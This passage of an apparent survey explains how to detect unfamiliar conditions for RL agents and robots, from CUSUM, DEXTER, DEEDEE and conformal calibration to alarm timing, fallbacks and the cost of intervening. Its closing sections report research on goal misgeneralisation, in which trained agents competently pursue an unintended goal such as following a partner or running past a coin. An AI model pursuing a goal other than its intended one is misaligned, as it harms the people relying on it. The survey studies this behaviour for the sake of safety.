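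They can also use different alarm levels for different situations. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a CUSUM whose alarm level depends on the current mode. This version detected changes sooner than a single global CUSUM, at the same or lower false alarm rates. The robot might have one level for corners and another for straight aisles.

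### DEXTER and noise with a memory

CUSUM can't detect a change if the scores it adds up don't respond to it. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that scores based on one-step prediction errors have this problem with anomalies that are correlated over time. For example, a smudged lens or a damaged joint produces errors that resemble the errors just before them. Earlier benchmarks instead mostly used noise that was independent at each step or a constant change such as altered gravity.

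They imitate such faults with autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on an earlier one:

Y(t) = φY(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here ε(t) is a fresh random shock and φ controls how much of the previous value remains. With φ = 0, successive errors might be 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and −1.1. With φ = 0.95, they might be 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. In a two-step version, Y(t) depends on Y(t − 2) instead.

Nasvytis and colleagues built three types of environment with this noise. In ARTS, the agent observes only the noise. In ARNO, the noise distorts the observations, as a faulty sensor would. In ARNS, it alters the state before each transition and so changes the dynamics. The agents trained with uncorrelated noise. Every test episode also began with uncorrelated noise, which the researchers made correlated at a random time without changing its magnitude. Because the noise itself was familiar, a detector had to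 respond to the new correlation.

ARTS shows most clearly why PEDM fails. During training, the current reading doesn't help predict the next one, so PEDM learns to predict the same wide spread of values every time. Correlated readings fall within that spread just as often as uncorrelated ones. Individual errors therefore have the same distribution before and after the change, and adding them up doesn't help detect the change.

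DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, scores a window of the last ten states. For each state coordinate, it computes several hundred features of the ten values, such as their median, number of peaks and correlation with earlier values. It passes these features to an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the training data at random values. Separating a window with unusual features from the rest usually takes fewer splits, so it gets a higher score. DEXTER averages the scores over the coordinates.

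DEXTER+C then applies CUSUM.

1. Developers run DEXTER on clean held-out data and compute the average score Ā from half of it.
2. On each episode in the other half, they run the cumulative sum and record its highest value.
3. They choose an alarm level that only a target share of those episodes exceeds. Nasvytis and colleagues used 1%.
4. During deployment, the detector updates S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + A(t) − Ā), where A(t) is the current DEXTER score, and raises an alarm when S exceeds that level.

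The 1% false-alarm rate applies to whole episodes, so it already allows for repeated testing and for dependence within an episode, but it holds only for episodes of similar length. The formula has no slack k, so in familiar conditions the total has no tendency to return to zero, and its likely maximum grows with time. For independent normal scores and 200-step episodes, a 1% rate would require an alarm level of nearly 40 standard deviations, compared with about 8 if k were 0.5. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take 30 to 40 steps without slack, compared with about 16 with k at 0.5.

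The published pseudocode has another flaw. It includes the reset at zero during deployment but omits it when setting the alarm level. If the researchers' code does the same, the level is too low, and under the same assumptions about 2% of clean episodes would raise an alarm instead of 1%.

Nasvytis and colleagues also added a CUSUM to PEDM (PEDM+C) to make the comparison fair. The table averages their results over one-step and two-step correlation and, except for ARTS, over three noise strengths. An episode with no alarm counts as a delay of its full length, about 200 steps.

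| Test | DEXTER, AUC | PEDM, AUC | DEXTER+C, delay | PEDM+C, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.86 | 0.51 | 24 | 200 |
| ARNO, CartPole | 0.88 | 0.57 | 17 | 146 |
| ARNO, Acrobot | 0.88 | 0.53 | 20 | 165 |
| ARNO, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.67 | 79 | 109 |
| ARNS, CartPole | 0.79 | 0.62 | 26 | 58 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 136 | 197 |

DEXTER is clearly better at detecting correlated noise on CartPole and Acrobot, but it has trouble with Reacher. PEDM did well in one Reacher case, where the arm's sensor noise gained one-step correlation. PEDM's AUC was between 0.81 and 0.87, and PEDM+C raised its alarm after about 20 steps.

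Results were mixed on the disturbances that Haider and colleagues introduced with PEDM. For severe disturbances on CartPole, PEDM's average AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.62 for DEXTER, and PEDM+C needed fewer than two steps on average to detect them. For minor disturbances on the same task, DEXTER scored higher, with 0.75 to PEDM's 0.65. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors, which makes sense if an agent may face both sudden, severe changes and slow or patterned ones.

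DEXTER's results for minor disturbances are suspicious, though. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.76 for all ten, and for nine of them it fell when the disturbance became severe. A detector that was responding to the disturbance should do better when it is larger. A likely explanation is the drift in scores over an episode described earlier, since clean steps in this test always came before disturbed ones. The researchers also reported whichever was larger, the AUC or 1 − AUC, so drift in either direction would count as success. This problem shouldn't affect ARTS, where the observations contain only noise, so the evidence that DEXTER can detect correlation is sound.

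The same reporting rule makes it harder to tell whether a high AUC would lead to an alarm. For a severe force on the Reacher arm, PEDM's AUC was 0.98, but PEDM+C took about 200 steps, which means it almost never raised an alarm. Either PEDM's scores fell after the change, which this one-sided CUSUM does not detect, or the alarm level was too high.

### Two statistics instead of hundreds

DEXTER computes 794 features per coordinate, according to Aljaafari and colleagues. Their detector DEEDEE, which they released in October 2025, keeps the ten-step window and the isolation forests but uses only two features. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to those before it:

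similarity = s · exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and s and σ are settings that developers choose. For a window of four speeds, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, with σ = 1 and the researchers' choice of s = 1.5, the mean is 1.0, d is 0.02 and the similarity is 1.47. If the last speed is 2.0 instead, the mean rises only to 1.25, but d is 3.02 and the similarity drops to 0.07.

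These are average AUCs over six tests for each task, with DEXTER's and PEDM's results from the same tests.

| Test | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARNO, CartPole | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| ARNO, Reacher | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| ARNS, CartPole | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

DEEDEE's main advantage was on Reacher, where DEXTER had struggled. In Aljaafari and colleagues' results, DEEDEE beat PEDM in 23 of the 24 tests, although they claim it did so in all 24. The exception was strong one-step sensor noise on Reacher, where PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. Both of DEEDEE's features contributed to its performance. On the ARNO tests, the average AUC was about 0.78 with only the mean, 0.82 with only the similarity and 0.86 with both.

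Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation. At least part of the reason is that correlation makes the mean of a window vary more. The average of ten uncorrelated errors is usually close to zero, because positive and negative errors cancel, and its standard deviation is 0.32 times that of a single error. With φ = 0.95, the errors in a window mostly share a sign, and the ratio is 0.92, almost three times as high, even though each error is no larger. With two-step correlation the ratio is 0.68, so the mean alone should still help, though less.

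DEEDEE also trains much faster. On 45 episodes of 100 steps each, training took 2.17 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE was therefore about 550 times as fast as DEXTER, close to the factor of 600 that Aljaafari and colleagues claim. They don't report how long each detector takes to score a step during deployment. They also announce a CUSUM version, DEEDEE+C, but don't describe it or report any detection delays, so it's unclear whether the higher AUC leads to faster alarms.

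On Haider and colleagues' disturbances, DEEDEE shows the same odd pattern as DEXTER. Its AUC on Pusher was 0.84 or 0.85 for every minor disturbance and never higher for the severe version. For severe disturbances on Reacher, its AUC averaged 0.68, compared with 0.89 for PEDM. Averaging over coordinates may also become a weakness in larger systems. If only one of 50 coordinates is abnormal, that coordinate's forest contributes a fiftieth of the total score.

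### Taking the threshold from ranked scores

Developers still need a principled way to turn clean scores into a threshold. Conformal calibration does this by ranking. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version, in which developers fit the detector on one set of familiar data and score a separate calibration set of n examples. A new example then gets a p-value:

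p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most α, the false alarm rate that the developers are willing to accept.

Suppose the robot's developers have 99 calibration scores and choose α = 0.05. If three of those scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100 = 0.04 and the detector raises an alarm. If seven are, p is 0.08 and it doesn't. With no ties, the detector raises an alarm whenever the new score is above the fifth-highest calibration score. If the new example is familiar, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and causing a false alarm. This is true even if the scores aren't normally distributed or the detector is bad at recognizing unfamiliar examples.

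It does require exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Consecutive steps of an episode aren't exchangeable, so developers can calibrate on whole episodes instead, using each episode's highest score or highest CUSUM total. If the highest total in 99 clean episodes is 12, an alarm triggered only by totals above 12 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in the next clean episode. With only 20 clean episodes, the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

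PEDM's threshold gets stricter as developers collect more clean data because it is the highest of n clean scores. Under the formula, this would set α to 1/(n + 1) if the scores were exchangeable, so α would shrink as n grows. With conformal calibration, developers fix α in advance, so more data makes the threshold more precise instead.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. With 99 independent scores and α = 0.05, the actual false alarm rate for a particular set has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so an unlucky developer could easily get 8%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stricter correction that holds for the actual calibration set with high probability, though it makes detection somewhat less sensitive. It also shows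 that p-values from the same calibration set are dependent, which invalidates some standard ways of combining them, such as Fisher's test.

Calibration data can also contain unnoticed anomalies, a problem that *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) investigates. If five of the 99 examples came from icy floors and had the five highest scores, the threshold would be one of those five scores. The detector would then miss any icy floor that scored at or below that threshold.

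A robot can also combine conformal p-values over time. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product that works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. It starts at 1, and each p-value p multiplies it by εp^(ε − 1). With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the product by 2.5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. In familiar conditions the factor averages 1, so the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the robot runs. Six p-values of 0.04 in a row would raise the product from 1 to 244 and trigger an alarm set at 100.

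This would solve the problem of repeated testing, but it has two drawbacks. First, the bound holds only if each p-value remains valid given the earlier ones, and dependence between steps can violate this condition. Second, the product usually shrinks in familiar conditions, because many factors are small and only rare large ones bring the average up to 1. After 200 familiar steps, the product would typically be about 10⁻¹⁷, and reaching 100 from there would take nearly 50 p-values of 0.04 instead of six. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software therefore includes a version with restarts, which is more sensitive to late changes.

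### Can calibration guarantee that a detector catches novelty?

Prashant and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee, that their detector, COTD, catches at least a share 1 − δ of OOD transitions, for a δ that developers choose. COTD uses an ensemble of conditional variational autoencoders. Each one compresses the next state into a short random code and then reconstructs that state from the code, using the current state in both steps. Reconstruction should work best for transitions that were common in training, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one.

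To calibrate COTD, developers run the policy in the training environment and rank all the reconstruction errors from lowest to highest. Five networks and 1,000 steps give 5,000 errors, so with δ = 0.05 the threshold is the 250th lowest. COTD raises an alarm only if all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold.

This threshold is very low, since 95% of familiar errors are at or above it. About 77% (0.95⁵) of familiar transitions would trigger an alarm if the five networks' errors were independent, and 95% would if the networks always agreed. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false alarm rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce false alarms.

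The calibration data contain no OOD transitions, however, so the ranking only shows how often errors on familiar transitions reach the threshold. To infer a detection rate, we have to assume that OOD transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones do. That is plausible for many severe changes, but not for all. If a jammed wheel keeps the robot still, the next state is almost the same as the current one, and the networks may reconstruct it more easily than normal movement.

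Even with this assumption, the rule for five networks doesn't guarantee a 95% detection rate. Each network has up to a 5% chance of an error below the threshold, and one such error is enough to cancel the alarm. These chances can add up to 25%, so without further assumptions the ensemble guarantees only a 75% detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms.

COTD ranked transitions fairly well. Prashant and colleagues tested it in four environments, using 1,000 unchanged episodes and 1,000 changed ones in each. Half the changed episodes had random disturbances to the actions, and half had random values for physical parameters such as gravity or mass. These are the average AUCs for the two types of change.

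| Environment | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The random parameter values could fall close to the training values, so some changed episodes may have been almost normal, which would lower every detector's AUC. For rare states in an unchanged environment, COTD was better than the dropout version of UBOOD in three environments and worse on Pendulum. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so these results don't test the guarantee. Testing it would require the detection and false alarm rates at a particular δ.

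Ordinary conformal calibration sets the threshold near the top of the familiar scores. This can limit false alarms if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't limit misses. Suppose a faulty detector ignores the robot and outputs a random number at every step. With conformal calibration at α = 0.05, it raises a false alarm on 5% of dry steps, which meets the limit, but it also misses 95% of icy steps.

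To limit misses, developers need examples of the novelty or an assumption about how much it raises the score. With 99 independent icy examples, they could set the threshold at the fifth-lowest icy score, which would give the detector at least a 95% chance of flagging another icy example of the same kind. This would hold only for ice, and the alarm might still come too late to prevent a collision.

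## Testing whether alarms come in time to prevent harm

If the warehouse robot needs one second to stop, an alarm on the first icy step can prevent a collision when the nearest rack is two seconds away, but not when it is half a second away. The AUC is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold or on what happens after the alarm. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues evaluated the same three detectors on how well each recognised a changed environment and on how often it raised an alarm while an accident was still preventable.

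### A robot arm and five changes

The agent controls a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. It has to pick up a box from a table and move it to a target position. The researchers trained the policy for 3 million steps, froze it, and ran 100 familiar episodes, in which only the box's starting position and the target position varied. The policy succeeded in 99.

Next, they ran the frozen policy for 100 episodes in each of five changed environments. They counted an episode as harmful if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

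| Environment | Change | Successes | Harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | none | 99 | 0 |
| Big box | twice the size in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Heavy box | 20 times the weight | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere | a sphere replaces the box | 56 | 36 |
| Edge position | the box starts near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 |
| Moving box | the box moves at 0.25 metres per second | 44 | 68 |

Task success is a poor measure of safety here. With the heavy box, the policy failed 18 times but caused harm 30 times, so in at least 12 episodes it dropped the box and still completed the task.

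The simplest detector measures the distance from the current state to the nearest states in the training data. The second, a recurrent network (LSTM), predicts several future states from past states. The third, PEDM, predicts one step ahead and also takes the agent's action into account. The researchers fitted all three on 100 familiar episodes. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from separate familiar episodes, so about 1% of familiar steps should raise a false alarm.

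### Detecting the change

The AUCs measure how well the detectors recognised a change. To calculate them, the researchers labelled every step in a changed environment OOD, whether or not anything went wrong.

| Environment | Nearest neighbours | LSTM | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Heavy box | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Sphere | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Edge position | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
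| Moving box | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The averages give a developer no reason to prefer one detector over another. Scores for the heavy box are low partly because of how the steps are labeled, as was true of the intermittent engine fault in the moon landing. Steps before the gripper touches the box count as OOD, but the detectors receive only positions and movements, so they can't distinguish a heavy box from any other until contact.

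### Buffer time and the last useful moment

Buffer time is the number of steps between the alarm and the harmful event:

buffer time = step of the harmful event − step of the alarm

If the alarm comes at step 12 and the box falls at step 30, the buffer time is 18 steps. In the sphere tests, the nearest-neighbour detector and the LSTM often raised the alarm only after the fall, even though their AUCs were almost the same as PEDM's.

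Whether 18 steps are enough depends on the fallback, which takes control after the alarm. Haider and colleagues used the simplest possible fallback, which stops the arm. To find the last step at which stopping would have prevented the harm, they replayed each harmful episode from identical starting conditions. They let the policy act until one step before the harmful event, then stopped the arm. If the harm still occurred, they replayed the episode and stopped the arm one step earlier, repeating this until stopping prevented the harm.

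| Environment | Harmful episodes | Preventable | Average buffer time needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Edge position | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

Even with perfect timing, stopping the arm would have prevented harm in only 27 of the 68 harmful moving-box episodes, probably because the box keeps moving after the arm stops. A different fallback might prevent harm in some of the other 41 episodes, where a better detector can't help.

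The search finds the latest step at which stopping prevents harm, but doesn't check whether stopping earlier would prevent it too. Suppose the arm stops while holding the moving box, and the box stays in the gripper. If the arm had stopped ten steps earlier, before gripping the box, the box might have slid off the table. An alarm at that earlier step would still count as timely, even though acting on it might not have prevented the fall.

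### Detecting the danger

The researchers then evaluated the detectors again, counting an alarm in a harmful episode as true only if it came before the last useful moment. They counted any alarm in a harmless episode as false, even though the environment had changed. Each cell gives the true alarm rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Environment | Nearest neighbours | LSTM | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
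| Big box | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Heavy box | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.58 / 0.97 | 0.69 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.98 |
| Edge position | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.52 |
| Moving box | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 1.00 | 0.29 / 1.00 |
| Average | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.81 |

The detectors' results now differ. PEDM raised timely alarms most often on average, and its lead was largest for the heavy box. The nearest-neighbour detector led only for the edge position, which is visible from the first step.

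The rates appear to be fractions of episodes, not steps. With the heavy box, 30 episodes were harmful and 70 were not, and PEDM's rates of 0.43 and 0.56 match 13/30 and 39/70. Every other rate in the table also corresponds to a whole number of episodes, but for the moving box this works only if the true alarm rate is a fraction of all 68 harmful episodes. A detector could have helped in only 27 of those, so none could have scored above 27/68, or about 0.40. PEDM's rate of 0.29 would then be 20/68, or 20 of the 27 episodes where it could have helped.

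In 100 heavy-box episodes, PEDM warned of 13 accidents in time and missed the other 17 or warned too late. It also raised an alarm in 39 harmless episodes. Only 13 of its 52 timely or false alarms, or 25%, came in time to prevent an accident, while 30% of all episodes were harmful, so an operator would learn little from an alarm about whether the box was going to fall. The policy failed only 18 times, so at least 21 of the 39 false alarms came in episodes that would have ended in success without a dangerous drop. Stopping the arm would have prevented those successes.

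These figures come from a single policy and a small sample. Alarms came in time in 13 of 30 harmful episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 61% for the true rate of timely alarms.

The false alarm rates also don't apply to normal operation, since all 70 harmless episodes involved a heavy box. Haider and colleagues don't report how many familiar episodes raised an alarm. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of 50-step episodes would contain at least one. Suppose one box in 100 is heavy. Over 10,000 episodes, PEDM would raise 13 timely alarms, 39 alarms in harmless heavy-box episodes, and about 3,900 in episodes with ordinary boxes. If the false alarms came in clusters, fewer ordinary episodes would contain one, but those episodes would probably still account for most of the alarms.

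### How the threshold affects the delay

A detector can rank unfamiliar steps well and still raise its alarm far too late. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues found that PEDM ranked first on AUC but took an average of 271.9 steps to raise an alarm after a change. Each episode had only 334 steps left at that point, and an episode without an alarm counted as a delay of 334. The researchers attribute the delay to their threshold, which they set at the highest score in held-out familiar data. Many scores rose after the change but stayed below that threshold.

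A detector that summarises a rolling window of recent observations had a slightly lower average AUC than PEDM (0.839 compared with 0.874), but its average delay was only 49.2 steps. When the researchers amplified every change in the lander's state, PEDM had an AUC of 0.927 and a delay of 297 steps, while the window detector had an AUC of 0.899 and a delay of 27 steps.

In the later comparison of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from familiar conditions, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The environments and anomalies also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

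As with RIQN's early alarms, a short delay may reflect frequent false alarms. At this threshold, a detector that raised alarms at random would raise its first about 20 steps after any change, not much later than PEDM. The wait is longer if false alarms come in clusters, and a CUSUM detector with a similar false alarm rate took 182.5 steps in the same comparison. But a delay means little unless researchers also measure how soon the detector raises an alarm in the same episode without the change.

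### Is it worth acting on the alarm?

Even a timely alarm may not be worth acting on if the response uses too many resources. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with two policies that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They saved the complete state of the robot and policy every 8 or 10 steps, then tried different responses from each saved state. They repeated each trial with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

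One policy failed 66 times under changed conditions. In 14 of these failures, continuing from at least one saved state would have been good enough. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it pauses, releases the object if necessary, and pulls back before the policy resumes. In other conditions, the same script made recovery less likely. The last moment when a response can help therefore depends on the response as well as the robot's state. The researchers tested responses throughout each episode, so they didn't have to assume that responding earlier is always at least as good as responding later.

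They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if every alarm makes it stop, reset and try again. In simplified form, the highest acceptable false alarm rate is

f* = p / (1 − p) × S / L

Here p is the share of attempts that would fail. S is the average loss avoided per failure by stopping early, counting missed failures as zero, and L is the extra loss from interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. Suppose 10% of attempts would fail, S is equivalent to 0.4 resets, and L is equivalent to 1.25 resets, including the replacement attempt. Then f* is 0.111 × 0.4 / 1.25, or about 3.6%. If the false-alarm rate is higher than that, the robot would do better to ignore the detector.

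In the researchers' simulations, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%, even for a hypothetical detector that identified every failure immediately. A real detector, tuned to a 5% false alarm rate, added about 0.08 resets per completed task. The real detectors passed 61 of 75 checks on conventional measures of accuracy and timing, but none of the 15 checks on resets per completed task showed that using them was better than never intervening.

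This result depends on what is lost when an attempt fails. Every failure in the study was an attempt that ran out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If each failure in the example also caused damage equivalent to two resets, which an early stop would prevent, S would rise to 2.4. L would rise to about 1.47, because the replacement attempt could cause damage too, and f* would be about 18%. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable for a robot that handles fragile parcels than for one that only loses time when it fails.

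### Predicting failure on physical robots

Developers who care more about danger than novelty could train a detector to predict danger directly. *SMARLA* (2023) did this for RL agents with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that estimates the probability of a safety violation from the agent's states and actions. But the detector has to learn from recorded violations, which are as hard to collect as other examples of anomalies.

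More recent studies have tested failure prediction on physical robots. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failures from the robot's planned movements, including on real picking tasks that were not in its training data. Across its tests as a whole, it raised alarms before the failures were visible. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) combine a detector for current failures with a prediction of the proposed action's outcome, and report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and in the real world. Both studies measure how early alarms come, but an early alarm may still leave too little time for a particular response. *PREFAIL* (2026) addresses this with a dataset of robots lifting and placing objects on a carrier, which marks the latest time at which an intervention could prevent each failure.

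The best way to combine signals also depends on how much harm a late alarm could cause. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses one score for unfamiliar observations and another for uncertainty in the robot's actions. The detector raised fewer false alarms when both scores had to exceed their thresholds, and it still predicted 91% of failures. Letting either score trigger an alarm gave earlier warnings and caught more failures. The paper suggests this second rule for robots that could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

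In a simulator, researchers can replay an accident from exactly the same state. They can't do this with a physical robot, but they can run many trials and choose at random whether the alarm triggers the fallback or is only logged. If the robot causes less harm when the fallback is connected, the alarm and fallback work together as a system, even if nobody knows the last moment when an alarm would have been useful in any one trial.

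### A test protocol

For the warehouse robot, a test that avoids these problems could follow seven steps.

1. Define the harm and the fallback before testing. The harm might be a collision above walking pace, and the fallback might be gentle braking. Some failures have no single harmful event, as when the robot never reaches the counter. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) dates such a failure from the point by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the stage that the failed run never reaches.
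2. Keep some kinds of change out of development entirely. If developers tune the detector on ice and worn tyres, they should test it on spilled oil and a jammed wheel. They should also choose the strength of each change by its effect on the robot, before they see any detector's scores. Mittag and colleagues did this and had to exclude 15 of 54 combinations of environment and anomaly, for example because a stronger setting had a weaker effect.
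3. Start each change at a random time. Mittag and colleagues started every anomaly one third of the way through the episode's maximum length. In a test like that, a timer that always went off at that step would have a delay of zero without detecting anything.
4. Run each episode again without the change, and report how many of these clean episodes raise an alarm. The clean runs also show how often a short delay is just a false alarm at a convenient time.
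5. Train several policies from different random seeds and fit the detectors separately to each. In a pilot with one policy and no clean runs for comparison, Mittag and colleagues found that giving the detector the agent's actions raised its AUC by 0.09. The full study, with ten policies per environment and matched clean runs, reduced this to the gain of 0.01 mentioned earlier.
6. Record the delay, the buffer time and any harm in every episode. In simulation, replay harmful episodes with the actual fallback, starting it at many different steps to check whether an early response can also cause harm.
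7. Connect the alarm to the fallback, and compare the number of accidents and completed deliveries with those of a robot that ignores the alarm. It is also worth including a robot that has no detector but always drives slowly. To estimate the true alarm rate to within about 10 percentage points, the developers need roughly 100 harmful episodes of each kind. If 30% of episodes with a given change are harmful, that takes about 320 episodes.

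## Choosing what to do after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the response to it is safe, and which responses are safe depends on the machine. A robot arm holds its position when it stops, so Haider and colleagues could use stopping as their only fallback. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-flight because it needs forward speed to stay in the air.

Before any adaptation, there are five main responses.

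| Response | Safe if | Unsafe example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue under closer watch | harm is unlikely and a later response would still work | the warehouse robot is already sliding towards a rack |
| Stop | standing still is safe | an aeroplane is in flight |
| Switch to a simpler controller | the controller doesn't rely on whatever has changed | a slow-driving routine steers by the greasy camera |
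| Ask an expert | the expert can see the problem and answer in time | an operator needs ten seconds, but the rack is two seconds away |
| Return to familiar states | such states still exist and the way back is safe | the robot reverses across the ice to reach a dry aisle |

For the aeroplane, the nearest equivalent to stopping might be switching to a simple autopilot that holds height and heading, provided the instruments it uses still work. Developers can also combine responses. For example, the robot could slow down first to give an operator more time to answer.

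### When intervening is worth the cost

Suppose p is the chance of harm if the agent continues, H is the cost of that harm, and c is the cost of intervening. If intervening removes the risk entirely, the agent should intervene when

p × H > c

If a collision is assigned a loss of 100 and stopping a loss of 2, the robot should stop when p, the probability of a collision if it continues, is above 2/100, or 2%. Continuing has an expected loss of 1 when p is 1% and 5 when p is 5%, so stopping is worthwhile only in the second case. If the robot could still stop safely a second later, p should include only collisions that a later stop couldn't prevent.

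Most responses reduce the risk without removing it. A response that lowers the probability of harm from p to q is worthwhile when (p − q) × H > c, where H is the size of the harm and c is the loss from the response itself. For example, if a collision has H = 100, a response with c = 2 that prevents half the collisions is worthwhile when p is above 4%. If several responses are available, the agent should choose the one with the lowest expected total loss.

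| Response | Chance of collision | Cost of response | Total if a collision costs 100 | Total if a collision costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10% | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Drive slowly | 3% | 1 | 4 | 31 |
| Stop | 1% | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Ask an operator to take over | 0.5% | 5 | 5.5 | 10 |

Stopping is best if the robot might hit a rack, but asking the operator is best if it might hit a person and the developers set the penalty for that at 1,000.

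### Why an anomaly score can't replace the chance of harm

The rule needs a probability of harm, which an anomaly score doesn't measure. A prediction error of 0.40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of a collision. Even a conformal p-value, which looks like a probability, would be wrong here, because it only ranks the score among scores from familiar cases and doesn't measure how often such scores lead to harm.

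Developers can calibrate the score by letting the robot continue after alarms, either in a simulator or among foam obstacles, and counting the collisions. The figures below are again invented.

| Anomaly score | Trials | Collisions | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| above 0.8 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

With a cut-off of 2%, the robot should stop only for scores in the middle band. The highest scores might come from a new floor covering that looks and feels unusual but has plenty of grip. No single threshold on this score would give the right decision in all three bands.

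Calibration takes a lot of data when the cut-off is low. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is below 2%, developers need about 149 collision-free trials. The estimates also apply only to the mix of changes in those trials. If half of the unusual floors are icy in winter and hardly any are in summer, the same score implies different risks in the two seasons.

### Confidently pursuing the wrong goal

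An agent that has learned the wrong goal may not seem uncertain. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that happened to match the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers replaced that partner with one that visited the places in the worst order, the agent followed the new partner.

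*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese usually require the same moves. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes and the highest possible return is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce a mouse with either goal.

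Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest concentrating training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, so that otherwise rare mazes with misplaced cheese become common in training. This reduced goal misgeneralisation in their gridworld tests but didn't eliminate it. The method requires a reliable reward in those mazes, and it can't help once developers have frozen and deployed the agent.

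### Do agents ask before they make a mistake?

A deployed agent could still ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using CoinRun, the platform game that Sedlmeier and colleagues used for PEOC. The coin was always at the far right during training but in a random place during testing. The agent had learned to run to the right, so it often jumped over the coin and continued to the wall.

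When the agent asked for help, a second policy, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the expert and chose the next action. The researchers used 1,000 levels to compare seven triggers for asking. Five measured the agent's uncertainty from its action probabilities, for example by their entropy or the probability of the most likely action. The other two used Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new ones by their distance from it. One version received the game image, and the other received the agent's internal representation of it.

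The agent performed better with each of the seven triggers than it did alone. But with the five action-based triggers, it mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Trinh and colleagues don't report how often each happened. With Deep SVDD on the internal representation, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

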